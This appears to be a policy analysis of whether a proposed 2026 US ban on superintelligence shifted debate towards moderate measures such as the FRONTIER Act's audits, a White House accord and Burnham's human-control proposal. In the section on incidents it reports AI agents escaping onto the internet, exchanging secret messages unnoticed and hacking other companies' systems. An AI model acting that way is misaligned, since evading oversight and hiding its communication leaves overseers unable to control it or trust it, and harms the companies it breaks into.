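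By October many Democrats regarded the FRONTIER Act as a nonstarter, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). They objected that it would override state laws, and party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. Neither complaint has much to do with how strict the bill is. Comparison with a ban on superintelligence can make compulsory audits seem milder, but it gives Democrats no reason to accept losing California's and New York's laws. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium on state laws, said that no compromise was possible unless Senator Maria Cantwell would discuss preemption seriously. The two sides could therefore agree on audits and still fail to pass a bill.

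Democrats responded with alternatives. Beyer and Representative Sara Jacobs promised a bill to create a federal agency that would set standards, along with an emergency switch for shutting down models. Cantwell published a plan for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. These ideas go further than the FRONTIER Act, as we would expect if the ban had widened the window. Hashim and Irwin give a more ordinary explanation, which is that Democrats feared Republicans would rush through their own bill before the new Congress met, and wanted an alternative to offer.

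Republican Brett Guthrie's change of position is hard to reconcile with a strong assimilation effect. His committee had put the moratorium on state AI laws in the House's 2025 bill. In October 2026, two weeks after Sanders and Casar introduced the ban, he said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" and partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. If the ban had made all AI regulation look extreme to Republicans, he would be expected to become more opposed to regulation. His reference to rogue models suggests he was responding to the incidents.

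### The White House accord

Trump was publicly opposed to strict controls when the ban reached Congress. On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States had to win the race with China. A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

The companies' main commitments resemble the FRONTIER Act, not the ban. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The FRONTIER Act had proposed compulsory independent audits in July, so the administration could have taken the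 idea from that bill without the ban.

The companies might have accepted voluntary audits to reduce the risk of a stricter law, just as technology companies accepted California's privacy bill. But the bargaining argument only works if the stricter law has a real chance of passing, and in September the ban had very little. New state laws were a more credible threat. Several company leaders, including Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, were also asking for more oversight. The Democrats' victory in November made a stricter federal law more likely, so it could have influenced the December deadlines.

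Casar had already rejected this approach on the day he introduced the ban, when he said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Voluntary audits could give Congress an excuse not to pass an audit law, though supporters of such a law may see them as progress.

The accord's name could make the ban sound more extreme. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to do the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots. Trump said he chose the term because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he did not link the choice to Sanders and Casar.

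### Anthropic's leaked draft

While a ban was under discussion, safety advocates compared Anthropic's weak draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators, but Hashim notes that Anthropic's lets evaluators certify themselves and never allows the government to set standards for them. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state AI laws and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

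The ban does not seem to have prompted Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that Anthropic had promoted the underlying ideas "for months" and that policymakers had asked to see them as a bill. Mowshowitz worried that the draft could anchor later negotiations.

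Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates' anger led Anthropic to promise changes. Cimino admitted that the language on preemption was "not precise enough". So a much more extreme proposal did not persuade these critics to accept a weak one. Their reaction is poor evidence of how an undecided senator would respond, though, because they already knew the bills well and had firm views.

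Hashim argues that the draft was especially badly timed. Obernolte and Trahan had written the FRONTIER Act when AI safety was much less prominent, and he thinks Congress should have been ready for something stronger by October. He attributes the change to the summer's incidents and warnings from AI company employees, and does not credit the ban.

### Burnham's call for human control

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to concern about superintelligence with a milder proposal than a ban. He called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure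 of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The order of events is consistent with the campaigners' case. More than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban, and the government refused. Less than three months after Sobel introduced his bill, the prime minister was using some of the same arguments for a smaller measure. Members of the European Parliament had responded to the 2023 pause letter in a similar way.

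But the demand for a ban did not produce a moderate British law. Sobel's own committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham could therefore sound more worried about AI while putting off domestic legislation. A government that wanted to avoid a fight with the AI industry might have made the same choice even if Sobel had never introduced a ban.

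### Did moderates or opponents make use of the ban?

The Alliance for Secure AI, which called for "a more measured approach", is the clearest example of a group using the ban to present its own position as moderate. The group does not seem to have changed its policy because of the ban. On September 2, the day before the announcement, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for an enforceable AI deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

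Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, asked for a similar agreement on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He wanted "basic inspections and safety standards" and did not compare them with a ban in the remarks Roll Call quoted. Xi was visiting Washington that week, so any politician with a plan for cooperation had a reason to publish it then.

ITIF's statement on the ban acknowledged that advanced AI raises "real questions" that policymakers should take seriously, rather than using the ban to attack all AI regulation. Schlangen came closer to linking the ban with other rules when he described it as part of a national "backlash" against AI. But most of his criticisms concern this bill's wording, and a legislator could agree with all of them and still vote for audits. The Kansas advertisement that warned voters about regulation by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is a better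 example of guilt by association, though it attacked them as politicians and did not depend on the ban.

Journalists can also blur the difference without meaning to discredit anyone. After the midterms, Wilkins quoted Ansari's call for a ban and then wrote that Representative Ted Lieu "likewise jumped on the wagon". Lieu's quoted remark only criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild", and he had signed the September letter with Obernolte. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Lieu wanted a ban. One article is little evidence about the press as a whole, but it shows that even sympathetic coverage can associate a moderate with a ban.

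### How much had changed before the ban?

Elmore published her list of shifts in June, so neither the ban nor the attacks that became public in July can explain them. Her examples also point less clearly to a move towards a pause than she suggests.

Mitt Romney's concern about extinction was not new. In December 2024 he had introduced a Senate bill on AI's dangers, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Elmore mentions the bill, although it weakens her example, because a retired senator repeating an old concern in stronger language is a smaller change than a sceptic becoming worried. Romney also no longer had to face voters, so speaking out carried little political risk.

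Elmore's example of a converted sceptic is David Sacks, who had said in 2025 that the government should "let the private sector cook". She says that a year later he shared part of a New York Times opinion article and wrote "Yes". The passage said that if AI executives' dire warnings were true, development should stop immediately, and that any other response would be "monstrous". The post is weak evidence that Sacks had come to support regulation, because someone who thinks the warnings are false can also agree with the passage. He had long criticised "AI doomers", so he may have been daring the executives to act on what they said.

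Elmore also sees a partial pause in the export controls that shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable. The controls would show that the government was willing to stop people using a leading model, but not necessarily that it accepted the case for a pause. The White House may have been punishing one company, since Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Anthropic also had a later version of Fable on the market by November, so the effect did not last. Elmore wrote about both Sacks and the controls the day after the events, and her reading needs independent confirmation.

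She adds that Americans rank AI danger above abortion and guns. This is consistent with AI's low rank in the Blue Rose survey if abortion and guns ranked even lower. If concern about AI was already rising before the ban, the autumn's activity would be less surprising.

### Incidents, capabilities and resignations

The strongest rival explanation for the new proposals is that AI agents had begun to cause visible harm. In their September announcement, Sanders and Casar described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to cases of AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. Trahan and Beyer cited some of the same events to support more moderate bills. If the incidents led some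 legislators to demand a ban and others to demand audits, both kinds of proposal would have become more common even if neither affected the other.

The effects of rapid AI progress are harder to separate from those of the ban. OpenAI released Astra on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so any change in legislators' views after September 3 could be a response to either. The effect of METR's November estimate is clearer because Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement soon afterward.

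Warnings from inside the companies came at about the same time. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care. In early October OpenAI also fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. These events probably contributed less than the security incidents to the bills of July and September, since most of those bills came first, but they could have influenced Cantwell's plan and the December deadlines. They may also have made the ban look less radical, because people with inside knowledge were describing similar dangers.

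The proposed ban did not inspire the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill or the ideas behind Anthropic's draft, because all of them came first. It also did not put an end to moderate proposals, since legislators and governments kept producing them. The timing cannot show how many legislators privately turned against a moderate bill, or whether Beyer, Cantwell and Burnham would have been more cautious if nobody had proposed a ban.

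A dated list of the FRONTIER Act's cosponsors would be more informative. The bill started with five in July, according to Ripon Advance. If many moderate legislators joined after the OpenAI attacks and few joined after September, the attacks would look more important than the ban. A jump in late September would be harder to interpret, because Sanders and Casar introduced the ban during Xi's visit and less than a week before Trump signed the accord.
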